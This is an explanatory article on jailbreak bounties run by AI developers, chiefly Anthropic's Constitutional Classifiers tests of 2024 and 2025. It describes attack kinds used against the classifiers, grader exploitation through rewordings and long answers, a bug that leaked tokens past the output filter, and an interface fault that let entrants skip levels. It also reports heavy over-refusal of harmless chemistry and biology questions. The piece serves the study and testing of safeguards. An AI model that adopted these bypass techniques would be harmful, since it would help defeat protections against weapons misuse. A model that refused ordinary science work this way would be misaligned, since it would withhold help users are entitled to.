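# Paid jailbreak challenges run by AI developers against their own safeguards

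## How a universal-jailbreak bounty works

In a universal-jailbreak bounty, an AI developer pays outsiders to defeat the safeguards on one of its models. Anthropic announced one in August 2024, and OpenAI followed in July 2025. Entrants try to get a model to answer a fixed list of dangerous questions, most often about biological weapons. Top prizes have ranged from $15,000 to $50,000.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they defeat

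A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks are narrow, relying on a particular wording that gets one answer and fails on the next question. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper on its first bounty, uses a similar definition and adds that such a method effectively turns the model into one without safeguards. Anthropic's earlier announcement of that bounty, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, described a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a consistent bypass "across a wide range of topics", but specified that a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

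"Safeguards" covers everything that blocks misuse. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate filters that score text for harm. An input classifier scores only the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores only the model's answer. Anthropic's output classifier can cut an answer off partway through. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The last layer is monitoring and account enforcement, which work partly after the fact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of how the company prepared a 2026 model for release, describes similar safeguards against cyber abuse: trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection.

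A helpful-only model is a version of the model without refusal training. A bounty uses its answers as a baseline for judging jailbreaks, because they show how much information the guarded model could have given an attacker.

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The term comes from older fields and fits this one imperfectly. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts think attacking a model through its prompts is more like stress testing than traditional cyber red-teaming. Bounty entrants attack the safeguards only by sending the model text or images, and Anthropic directs anyone who finds a security flaw in its computer systems to a different reporting channel.

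### Why the prize is for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks rather than for any forbidden answer because it worries most about non-experts who want to carry out a complicated scientific process and cannot do it alone. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model seriously helps such a person only if its answers meet three conditions. They must be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one. They must cover most of the steps, because a process with a gap in the middle does not work. They must also be detailed, because general encyclopaedia knowledge does not tell anyone how to carry out a procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, while a narrow one usually covers too few steps.

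A jailbreak's coverage matters a lot when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose a process has ten steps, a novice needs a good answer to every one, and the chances are independent. If a jailbreak produces a good answer 95% of the time, the novice gets all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it produces one 60% of the time, the probability is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues built a model of this type, which also allows for partial answers, and concluded that safeguards that sometimes fail could still reduce an attacker's gain by orders of magnitude when the process is long. They offer it as an illustration, not an estimate, and name independence as one of its simplifications. This is a large simplification because someone stuck on a step can try again, switch to a second jailbreak or look the matter up elsewhere, all of which narrow the gap between 60% and 0.6%.

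### From application to payment

The developer first picks the target questions, a fixed list that an entrant must get the model to answer. Anthropic's 2024 bounty had ten, all on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Anthropic chose questions that did not themselves reveal dangerous information. The choice matters because some questions turned out to be far easier to get answered than others. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered. Anthropic's ongoing programme limits the list to biology, according to the Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Entrants see the list only after Anthropic has accepted them, and they may not publish it.

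Participants must apply. For its 2024 bounty, Anthropic asked applicants open-ended questions, had its model Claude 3 Opus score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the high scorers. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience. Both companies now require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has said it limits entry to invitees because a smaller field lets its staff respond to submissions quickly.

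An accepted entrant then gets access to the guarded model. In Anthropic's ongoing programme, entrants receive a free model alias, a separate name for calling a copy of the company's most advanced model with the same classifiers as the live version. One aim of the programme, according to the Claude Help Center, is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring notices the attacks. In 2024, entrants instead attacked a system that Anthropic had not yet released, and Anthropic described its architecture to them. HackerOne, whose platform Anthropic uses, recommends in *AI Bug Bounty* that developers freeze non-critical updates while a bounty runs, so that the system doesn't keep changing while researchers attack it.

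When entrants think they have a jailbreak, they submit a report with the model's answers to the target questions. In 2024, they also had to include the messages' identification numbers and, if their method produced encoded or otherwise disguised text, a plain version for the grader to read. If a report reached the pass mark on at least two questions, Anthropic used the identification numbers to retrieve the real exchange from its records and graded it again. For most of the programme, entrants who fell short learned which answers had passed, but not the scores, and could resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker would get no such feedback, so in this respect the test was harder on the safeguards than ordinary misuse would be.

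The size of the payment depends on how the submission is graded. Anthropic's 2024 bounty paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. Its ongoing programme pays up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, and Anthropic sets the amount at its sole discretion on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy. OpenAI's biology bounty offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and may make smaller awards for partial success. Anthropic's entrants may say that they took part, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

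### Grading an answer against a rubric

The hardest part of the procedure is deciding whether a model has "answered" a question, because a guarded model often gives something between a refusal and a full answer, such as a vague outline or a correct account of a related but harmless topic. To score answers with a rubric, the developer asks a helpful-only model each target question several times and lists the key points that commonly appear in its answers. A language model then counts how many of these points appear in an entrant's answer. Anthropic tells this grader to ignore any commands hidden in the submitted text, because an entrant could try to jailbreak the grader too.

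In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, an answer passed if it reached half the average score of answers from a helpful-only model. A rubric for a harmless question, such as how to bake sourdough bread, might have twelve points, including the ratio of water to flour, the amount of salt and the oven temperature. If three helpful-only answers contain nine, ten and eleven of these points, their average is ten, so the pass mark is five rather than six, which would be half of the rubric. An answer that gives the water ratio, the salt, the kneading, the first rise and the oven temperature would pass with five points, while one that covers only four points would fail.

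The passing answer would not produce a good loaf, because it leaves out the starter. A 50% threshold is therefore lenient, and Sharma and colleagues also reported results at a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the helpful-only model's. In the bread example, that means a score of about ten. The rubric also rewards length, because a very long answer about baking in general will hit many of its points. Something similar happened in 2024, when the strongest reports relied mainly on innocuous rewordings of the questions and on long outputs. Anthropic's researchers read the answers and judged many of them much less useful than their scores implied. That judgement is plausible, though Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards.

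### Why ordinary bug bounties leave jailbreaks out

Software companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws, and OpenAI began doing so well before anyone offered it universal jailbreaks for money. OpenAI (2023) announced its bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, on Bugcrowd's platform. Jailbreaks of ChatGPT were already circulating, but the rules excluded them. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the rule that issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service, and OpenAI's reason that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." OpenAI asked people to submit jailbreaks through a feedback form, unpaid. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, criticised a different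 rule, which banned researchers from publishing their findings. She told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements without guaranteed pay.

OpenAI's reason for the exclusion reflects a real difference between jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws. A typical software flaw is a specific mistake in code that the same steps trigger each time, and a good correction doesn't affect honest users. A model's output varies between attempts, so a jailbreak has a success rate, and someone must decide what rate is high enough. Fixing a jailbreak usually means making a filter stricter, which also blocks students and chemists who mean no harm. Anthropic's 2024 prototype withstood its bounty with settings that would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell as a product. Deciding whether an output is harmful also takes judgement. An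 intruder who reads someone else's account has plainly broken in, but a paragraph of chemistry may be dangerous in one context and suitable for a school textbook in another. Sharma and colleagues list this among the limits of their own grading, which had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions.

The universal-jailbreak bounty avoids some of these problems by narrowing an open-ended task to a fixed list of questions on a single subject, with a pass mark that makes it possible to name a winner. This narrowing does not reduce the cost of the fix.

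OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from its general programmes, including the public Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March 2026 for misuse problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent. OpenAI (2026) requires such a hijack to work at least 50% of the time, so it accepts attacks that do not succeed on every attempt. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward case by case, but only where there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", wording very close to OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. For biological risk, OpenAI refers researchers to separate private campaigns. Anthropic, by contrast, was already running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models before August 2024, and its universal-jailbreak programme grew out of that.

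### Safety policies and the demand for evidence

The companies' own safety policies gave them a further reason to run bounties. Both have published rules that let them sell a model above a certain level of dangerous capability only if it has adequate safeguards. Each company therefore needs a way to show that its safeguards work, and failed attacks in a bounty are evidence of this.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. When Anthropic announced its May 2025 bounty in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), it described the classifiers under attack as part of what it had built to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. The bounty itself later became one of the protections. In a description of its ASL-3 measures, Anthropic lists rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks alongside offline classifiers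 and hired firms that watch forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks.

OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines a "High" level of biological and chemical capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic had the same kind of person in mind. OpenAI may deploy a model at that level only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff must make the case in a Safeguards Report detailing how well each safeguard works. They can claim in it, among other things, that the model's refusals are robust to jailbreaks. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the report, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that these reports parallel Anthropic's policy.

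A bounty suits this purpose because skilled people with no stake in the launch try to break the system for money, and the developer can count how many succeed. A company's own testers cannot supply this evidence. OpenAI's framework does not require a bounty, however. It provides for outside stress testing of safeguards if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and good testers are available, and it lets OpenAI choose the measure and threshold for each safeguard. The framework's requirement for High models has applied in practice, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and cybersecurity. The framework may soon change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026 after its Astra model came near the "Critical" threshold for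 cyber capability, one level above High.

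## The invited test of Anthropic's prototype classifiers in 2024

Anthropic announced the first universal-jailbreak bounty on 8 August 2024 and gave people until 16 August to apply. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, ran the programme through HackerOne, and said it would contact selected applicants in the autumn. At the time, most companies relied on refusal training alone. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that every deployed model was "jailbreakable to some extent". Axios also reported that Anthropic would accept only repeatable flaws that drew many kinds of bad output from a model, so a model revealing someone's credit card number once would not count.

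Anthropic had named both CBRN weapons and cybersecurity as subjects for the bounty, but the two-month test that followed covered only CBRN. Participants attacked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the Constitutional Classifiers.

### How the first classifiers worked

Anthropic's researchers had first tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning the model itself on successful attacks. The training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from prose to computer code. The researchers also tried using ordinary language models as classifiers, with instructions to look for harm, and had outside specialists attack them. Sharma and colleagues preferred to fine-tune a model specifically for classification, because they could then correct particular weaknesses with new training data and run the classifier at lower cost.

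Anthropic generates the training data from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into allowed and forbidden categories. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. A helpful-only model writes questions across these categories and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second step removes any refusals. Anthropic then translates the examples, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. For the prototype, Anthropic also added attacks that a language model had written from descriptions of known techniques, along with harmless questions to balance them. Together, these additions usually made up less than 2% of the training examples. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting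 examples by hand.

Anthropic trained the input classifier to block both harmful prompts and prompts that set up a code or otherwise arrange for an answer that can't be understood without the prompt. The second group was included because the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt and could misclassify a disguised answer as harmless.

The output classifier checks an answer while the model is writing it. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chatbot displays them as they are produced. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, and the user keeps only the text already displayed.

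Anthropic trained the output classifier by minimising a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, pₖ), with the sum running over k = 1, 2, …, T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is larger the further the estimate is from y. For a harmful answer it equals −ln pₖ, so an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Because the sum includes every position in the answer, the total loss is lower if the classifier recognises a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the standard loss for predicting the next token, the task language models are first trained on. Including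 it discourages the classifier from losing its general language ability as it specialises, and λ sets the weight of this term.

In training, pₖ could be either the classifier's fresh score at each token or its highest score so far. Using the highest score matches how the system runs, because a lower score later cannot restore an answer the system has already stopped. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6, the user never sees the third token. But training on the highest score alone can be unstable, since the classifier then learns only from the token with that score. Anthropic therefore started with the fresh scores and shifted gradually to the highest score so far, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

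In Anthropic's comparisons, a classifier that answered in words, as the input classifier does, was more accurate than one that produced a numerical score at each token. Anthropic kept the less accurate design for outputs because it simplified checking an answer as the model wrote it.

### Entrants, payments and hours

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. The group ranged from professors and professional red-teamers to newcomers, and most had attacked language models before. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent the system at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Someone could meet that threshold in an afternoon, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people made a sustained attempt.

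Entrants had ten target questions and, for most of the programme, one retry with feedback. The pass mark was half the average helpful-only score, but partial jailbreaks also earned money. Anthropic's payments totalled about $95,000. Almost $3,000 of this went to people who answered a survey about their working hours. They received $50 per response and were told explicitly that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported.

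Anthropic needed the survey because its records show when people sent queries but not how long they spent thinking between them. The researchers divided time into equal intervals and counted a person as working in any interval in which they sent a query. They then estimated total effort by multiplying the number of working intervals by their length. With 30-minute intervals, for example, someone who sent queries at 10:02, 10:10 and 11:40 would be credited with one hour, because the first two queries fall in the same interval. The researchers chose the interval length that brought the estimated total for 69 survey respondents closest to the hours those people had reported.

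This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the active entrants did all of that work, they averaged about 26 hours each. The researchers used a bootstrap to get the interval. They drew new samples from the 69 respondents 100,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the total for each sample. To check whether the resulting spread was wide enough, they ran 1,000 trials in which they fitted the method to 45 respondents and used it to predict the hours of the other 24. The range had to run from roughly the 0.05th percentile of the bootstrap results to the 99.95th to contain the right answer in 90% of the trials, far wider than the 5th to 95th percentiles of an ordinary 90% bootstrap interval.

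The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic advertised is therefore the cautious end of its range. Two further problems are harder to quantify. People may overstate their hours, which would inflate the estimate, and those who answer a survey halfway through a programme may be keener than those who don't. Automated attacks could also have distorted the figure, because a script can send queries for hours unattended, but when the researchers excluded queries that arrived too fast for a human to type, the mean changed by less than 150 hours.

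### What the entrants achieved

Anthropic received 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions, even at the half-detail threshold. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 reports because 17 were not applicable, nine were on the wrong subject, and later submissions replaced the other two. Of the remaining 85, nine answered more than six questions at the half-detail threshold. When they required answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's, the best report answered five.

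A real attacker could switch between jailbreaks from one question to the next, so the researchers also pooled each entrant's reports. The best entrant's pooled reports answered six of the ten questions at full detail. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, stated that nobody had got more than five of the ten questions answered. This is true of single reports at full detail, but nine reports did better at half detail.

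At half detail, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Someone might have won the bounty if all ten questions had been like the easiest, and the same classifiers would have looked far stronger if all ten had been like the hardest. Anthropic did not publish the full set of questions, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the questions matched what an attacker would need to know.

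Entrants tried many kinds of attack, including conversations that escalated gradually, role-play, encoded text, text inside images, and harmful tasks broken into innocent-looking parts. Some used other language models to help. The successful reports did not include several well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. These older methods leave the harmful intent of the request visible to a classifier.

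To find out which safeguard was stopping the attacks, the researchers ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against models with different protections. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's.

| Protection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
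| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference to these prompts. The input classifier cut the success rate by a factor of seven, and the output classifier cut it by a further factor of four. Only 16% of the attacks worked even on a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because entrants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so that even a model that answered them did not give the information the grader checked for. Attackers who disguise a question by making it vaguer tend to get a vaguer answer.

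However, the comparison probably makes the classifiers look more effective than they were. Entrants wrote these prompts to beat the full system. Against refusal training alone, they would have used the simpler attacks that are known to defeat it, and more than 14% would presumably have succeeded. The rates also apply to single prompts, so an attacker who can send hundreds has a much better chance than 0.5% of eventually getting an answer.

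### Refusals, the grader and a software error

The prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which limits what its success can show, because a filter that refused everything would withstand every attack. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told MIT Technology Review that the system often refused "basic, non-malicious questions about biology, chemistry, and so on." He still considered the evaluation unusually large and thought it clearly demonstrated the system's robustness against attacks that defeat most other models.

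Anthropic chose the thresholds for robustness, knowing that this would raise the refusal rate. The bounty showed that a classifier could hold off this group of attackers at the expense of more refusals, which had been in doubt when every deployed model was open to jailbreaks. Anthropic later built a version that refused less, about 1.7% of traffic under the same rules, but the bounty's entrants had not attacked that version.

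The grader was the weakest part of the test, and the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited it with harmless rewordings and very long answers. On one question, graded out of twelve points, a helpful-only model's answers averaged 9.2, so the pass mark was five. Sharma and colleagues describe a report that scored five by joining the answers to four prompts, two of which added nothing to the score. Another report scored eight with one short question that never mentioned the dangerous substance. The researchers judged both reports less useful to an attacker than a helpful-only model's answer.

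If that judgement is right, the nine best reports look more dangerous than they were. The payment rules bias the results in the other direction. Entrants earned the money for a question once their answer reached half detail, and got nothing extra for a better one. Nobody answered more than six questions in full, but entrants had no financial reason to try for full answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

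One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers then found that a bug in the software around the classifiers had let the user receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier flagged an answer as harmful. Anthropic did not count the report as a defeat of the classifiers.

That is a fair decision for a paper about classifiers, but which component failed matters less to someone who wants to know whether the safeguards held. An attacker gets the same text either way, and the entrant had found a way through the system as Anthropic was running it. Sharma and colleagues accept that developers must test the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

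### What six answers out of ten are worth

How much would an attacker gain from a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions? Sharma and colleagues approach this with their model of a long process, in which all N steps must succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time with less than that. They base the attacker's chances on the best entrant, who got six questions answered in full. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The chance of completing a step is then:

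0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The attacker's chance of success at each step is 0.95 without safeguards and 0.77 with them. Over N steps, the safeguards divide the chance of success by (0.95/0.77)ᴺ, or about 1.23ᴺ. The difference is small for a single step. For ten steps, the chance falls from about 60% to 7%, roughly an eightfold reduction. For 50 steps, it falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002%, a reduction of about 36,000 times, which the paper gives as a median of 10⁵.

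Sharma and colleagues regard 60% as generous to the attacker, because it reflects the best of more than a hundred people, who had feedback on their answers and a grader that was easy to exploit. The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that the steps are independent, meaning that getting a full answer at one step doesn't change the chance of getting one at the next, and the result would be very different under another assumption.

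If a novice attacker notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, the probability of completing a step rises from 0.77 to 1 − 0.23², or about 0.95. The safeguards then force the attacker to make one extra attempt on some steps. Over 50 steps, the attacker succeeds 6.6% of the time with the safeguards and 88% of the time without them, so the safeguards reduce the chance of success by a factor of 13 instead of 36,000. With a second retry, the reduction almost disappears. These figures understate the safeguards' effect on many real processes. An attacker may not discover a mistake until the end, each attempt takes time and materials, and asking again doesn't help if the model keeps withholding the same detail. But Sharma and colleagues agree that non-experts could recover from some errors by asking further questions.

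Differences in difficulty between steps help the defender. The bounty found large differences between its ten questions, so suppose that the attacker always gets full answers for 30 of the 50 steps and half-detailed answers for the other 20. The average is the same as before, but the attacker now has to get through 20 weak steps every time, so the reduction grows to about 376,000-fold.

The most serious departure from independence is a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who has one and gets a full answer at the first step will get full answers at all the others. If 1% of attackers have such a jailbreak and the other 99% face the odds in the paper, nearly all the successes over 50 steps come from that 1%, and the average reduction is only about 100-fold, however badly the other attackers do.

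| Assumption for a 50-step process | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, as in the paper | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |
| One retry at each step | 88% | 6.6% | about 13 times |
| Two retries at each step | 99% | 54% | about 1.8 times |
| Same 20 steps always half-answered | 7.7% | 0.00002% | about 376,000 times |
| 1% of attackers have a universal jailbreak | 7.7% | 0.08% | about 100 times |

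The large reduction in the paper thus depends on universal jailbreaks being extremely rare among attackers. The bounty gives some support for this, since 183 active entrants found none that defeated the classifiers. But it cannot show that fewer than one attacker in 36,000 would have one, which is roughly the rarity required for the model's figure of 36,000 to be meaningful. Attackers also do not have to find a jailbreak themselves, because once somebody publishes one, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the weakness.

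### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak. He wrote on 3 February 2025, the day Anthropic published the results, that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have revealed "concerning gaps" in the protection.

The authors base their reply on their focus on novices. They model a long process in which a partial jailbreak leaves a novice with very little chance of succeeding. In the MIT Technology Review article that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, distinguished jailbreaks that get "a tiny little bit of harmful stuff" out of a model, such as swearing, from those that switch its safety mechanisms off completely. He cared about how much effort a jailbreak takes, because enough effort deters a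 lot of people, and he did not claim that the system was bulletproof.

Sharma's contrast leaves out the cases that trouble Willison. An answer to a question about chemical or biological weapons is far more serious than swearing, even if the same method fails on the next question. In the N-step model, such an answer matters most when the attacker needs to complete only a few steps. With three steps, the safeguards cut the attacker's chance of success by less than half. A narrow jailbreak could be enough for a trained chemist who is stuck at one point in a process and doesn't need the other answers. Anthropic's focus on novices is defensible, since there are many more of them and they have more to gain from a model, but that choice gives less weight to attackers like the chemist.

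Willison's objection applies more to the headline than to the programme. Anthropic paid for partial results, and the paper reports how many questions each attempt answered and how often each question was answered. It shows that some reports reached seven answers out of ten at half detail, which a reader might find alarming. The bar of ten out of ten was stricter than the paper's own definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires success on "the vast majority" of questions. This made no difference at full detail, because no report got beyond five. At half detail it could matter, depending on how many questions count as a vast majority.

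Sharma and colleagues combined each entrant's reports but did not combine reports from different entrants. Even the hardest question had four successful reports at half detail, so a group that shared its methods could have collected passing answers to all ten questions. The researchers' doubts about the usefulness of those answers would still apply. Anthropic has nevertheless kept its ongoing programme focused on universal jailbreaks.

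## Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025

The 2024 prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be used in a product, so Anthropic's researchers built a version that refused far fewer and needed less computing power, and tested it on thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks. They published the results of this test and of the 2024 bounty on 3 February 2025, and the same day invited the public to attack a guarded copy of Claude for a week. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

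### What changed from the prototype

Anthropic had built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. For the new version, it used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, to guard the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues started from a version of Haiku that had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. In their tests, a version already trained to refuse made a worse classifier, probably because that training used a different concept of harm. Such a model may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the classifier needs to identify only chemical weapons.

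Anthropic also narrowed the constitution, or written rules, from all CBRN weapons in the prototype to chemical weapons only. It greatly expanded the list of permitted content, which included school chemistry, cooking, cleaning products and laboratory safety, as well as requests unrelated to chemistry, such as writing a film review. The list even included harmful requests on other subjects, such as computer hacking, because Anthropic wanted these classifiers to catch only chemical weapons content.

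Training the filter on a longer list of harmless content improved its robustness by more than 40% in the researchers' comparison, because it let Anthropic set a lower threshold for blocking. Anthropic first decides how many harmless conversations it is willing to block, then sets the threshold as low as that limit allows. Suppose a badly trained classifier gives harmless chemistry homework scores of up to 0.8. The threshold then has to be about 0.8, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If better training lowers the homework scores to 0.3 or less, Anthropic can lower the threshold to 0.4 and block the same attack.

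For the new version, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to refusals in longer conversations, and the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, refusals could rise by at most five percentage points.

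Anthropic also used more training data and more ways of rewording it. It dropped the prototype's attacks that a language model had written from descriptions of known techniques. The harmless examples that came with those attacks were too close to the forbidden content, which made it harder to train the system to distinguish the two.

### The automated results

To test the new classifiers, the researchers took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them in thousands of ways. They combined published jailbreaks, methods that Anthropic's own testers had found, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. A held-out set of 5,681 prompts used methods absent from the classifiers' training data, and some of its attacks were designed specifically to get past classifiers.

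The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That is a drop of 81.6 percentage points, or about 95%, which TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* wrongly called an 81.6% reduction. A jailbreak had to meet a lower standard to count as a success than in the bounty, which makes the result a little more impressive. The answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only answer, including at least two harmful ones, and a language model had to classify it as answering the question.

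The 86% is much higher than the 14% of sampled bounty prompts that got past refusal training in 2024, mostly because the automated test left out prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model. Most of the prompts in the bounty sample failed on such a model.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, mostly from processing prompts. In the traffic sample used for this estimate, the average prompt was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so prompts made up roughly 97% of the text the classifiers had to process.

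Refusals of ordinary Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which is not a statistically significant increase. The paper's appendices show that people who ask about chemistry would have noticed the classifiers much more.

| Questions or conversations | Refusals added by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 points |
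| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4 points |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% of questions |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% of questions |

A filter that blocks a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions would be a serious nuisance to a working chemist. Sharma and colleagues attribute the blocking to the small classifier's limited ability to handle difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, but cost more to run.

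The researchers also checked whether the output classifier stopped harmful answers soon enough. They cut each answer at the token where the classifier would have intervened and had a language model check the text before the cut. In 117 of 10,000 cases, the user would already have seen harmful information.

No single way of altering the text got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the new classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks. The inference is weak because the test used stored prompts, and a person whose attempt is blocked can change it and try again. The public challenge would test the classifiers against people who could do this.

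### Which version the public attacked

Anthropic never said exactly which classifiers the public attacked. Sharma and colleagues described the target as "a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is guarded using our new technique". In their notice to researchers, they called it a "temporary live demo version of a Constitutional Classifiers system". Neither description gives the classifiers' size, their thresholds or the release of Claude they guarded.

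Two facts suggest that the challenge used the cheaper version or something close to it. The challenge was about chemical weapons, the only subject that version's classifiers covered. Also, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's later account of how it replaced the system, describes a first generation of classifiers that cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and says that people found one universal jailbreak against it. But that account treats the company's tests as a single bug bounty and does not mention the prototype's much higher refusal rate.

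Anthropic published no refusal rate for the demo, and it could have run the demo with stricter thresholds than those behind the 0.38-point figure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many harmless questions the system would have refused during the five days it held out, which limits what the challenge can prove.

### From 3 to 10 February

The challenge had eight questions, arranged as levels. Simon Willison, who had criticised the 2024 bounty for asking only for universal jailbreaks, quoted the first question in a blog post on launch day. It was about protective precautions for handling a dangerous chemical. Willison gave the same question to R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it answered confidently, with a disclaimer at the end.

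On the first day, a fault in the interface let some people move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. They included Pliny the Liberator, a well-known author of jailbreaks. VentureBeat added that nobody had yet broken the system by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic did not mention the fault when it published the results, so it is unclear whether its counts of who passed each level include those people. The fault probably did not affect the prizes, because Anthropic examined the winning entries itself and the first full pass came days later.

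Anthropic offered no prize money at first. TechRadar quoted a complaint on Twitter that the company was having the community do its work "with no reward". On 5 February Anthropic announced two prizes, $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It gave no reason for the change. Anyone who joined for the money had about five days instead of seven.

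Nobody passed the eighth level in the first five days. On 9 February Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, announced in a post that one person had passed it and that a universal jailbreak "has yet to be found" (The Decoder, 2025). By the time the challenge closed on 10 February, three more entries had passed every level, and one of the four had used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic published the results on 13 February and added the winners' names five days later.

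### Who the 339 participants were

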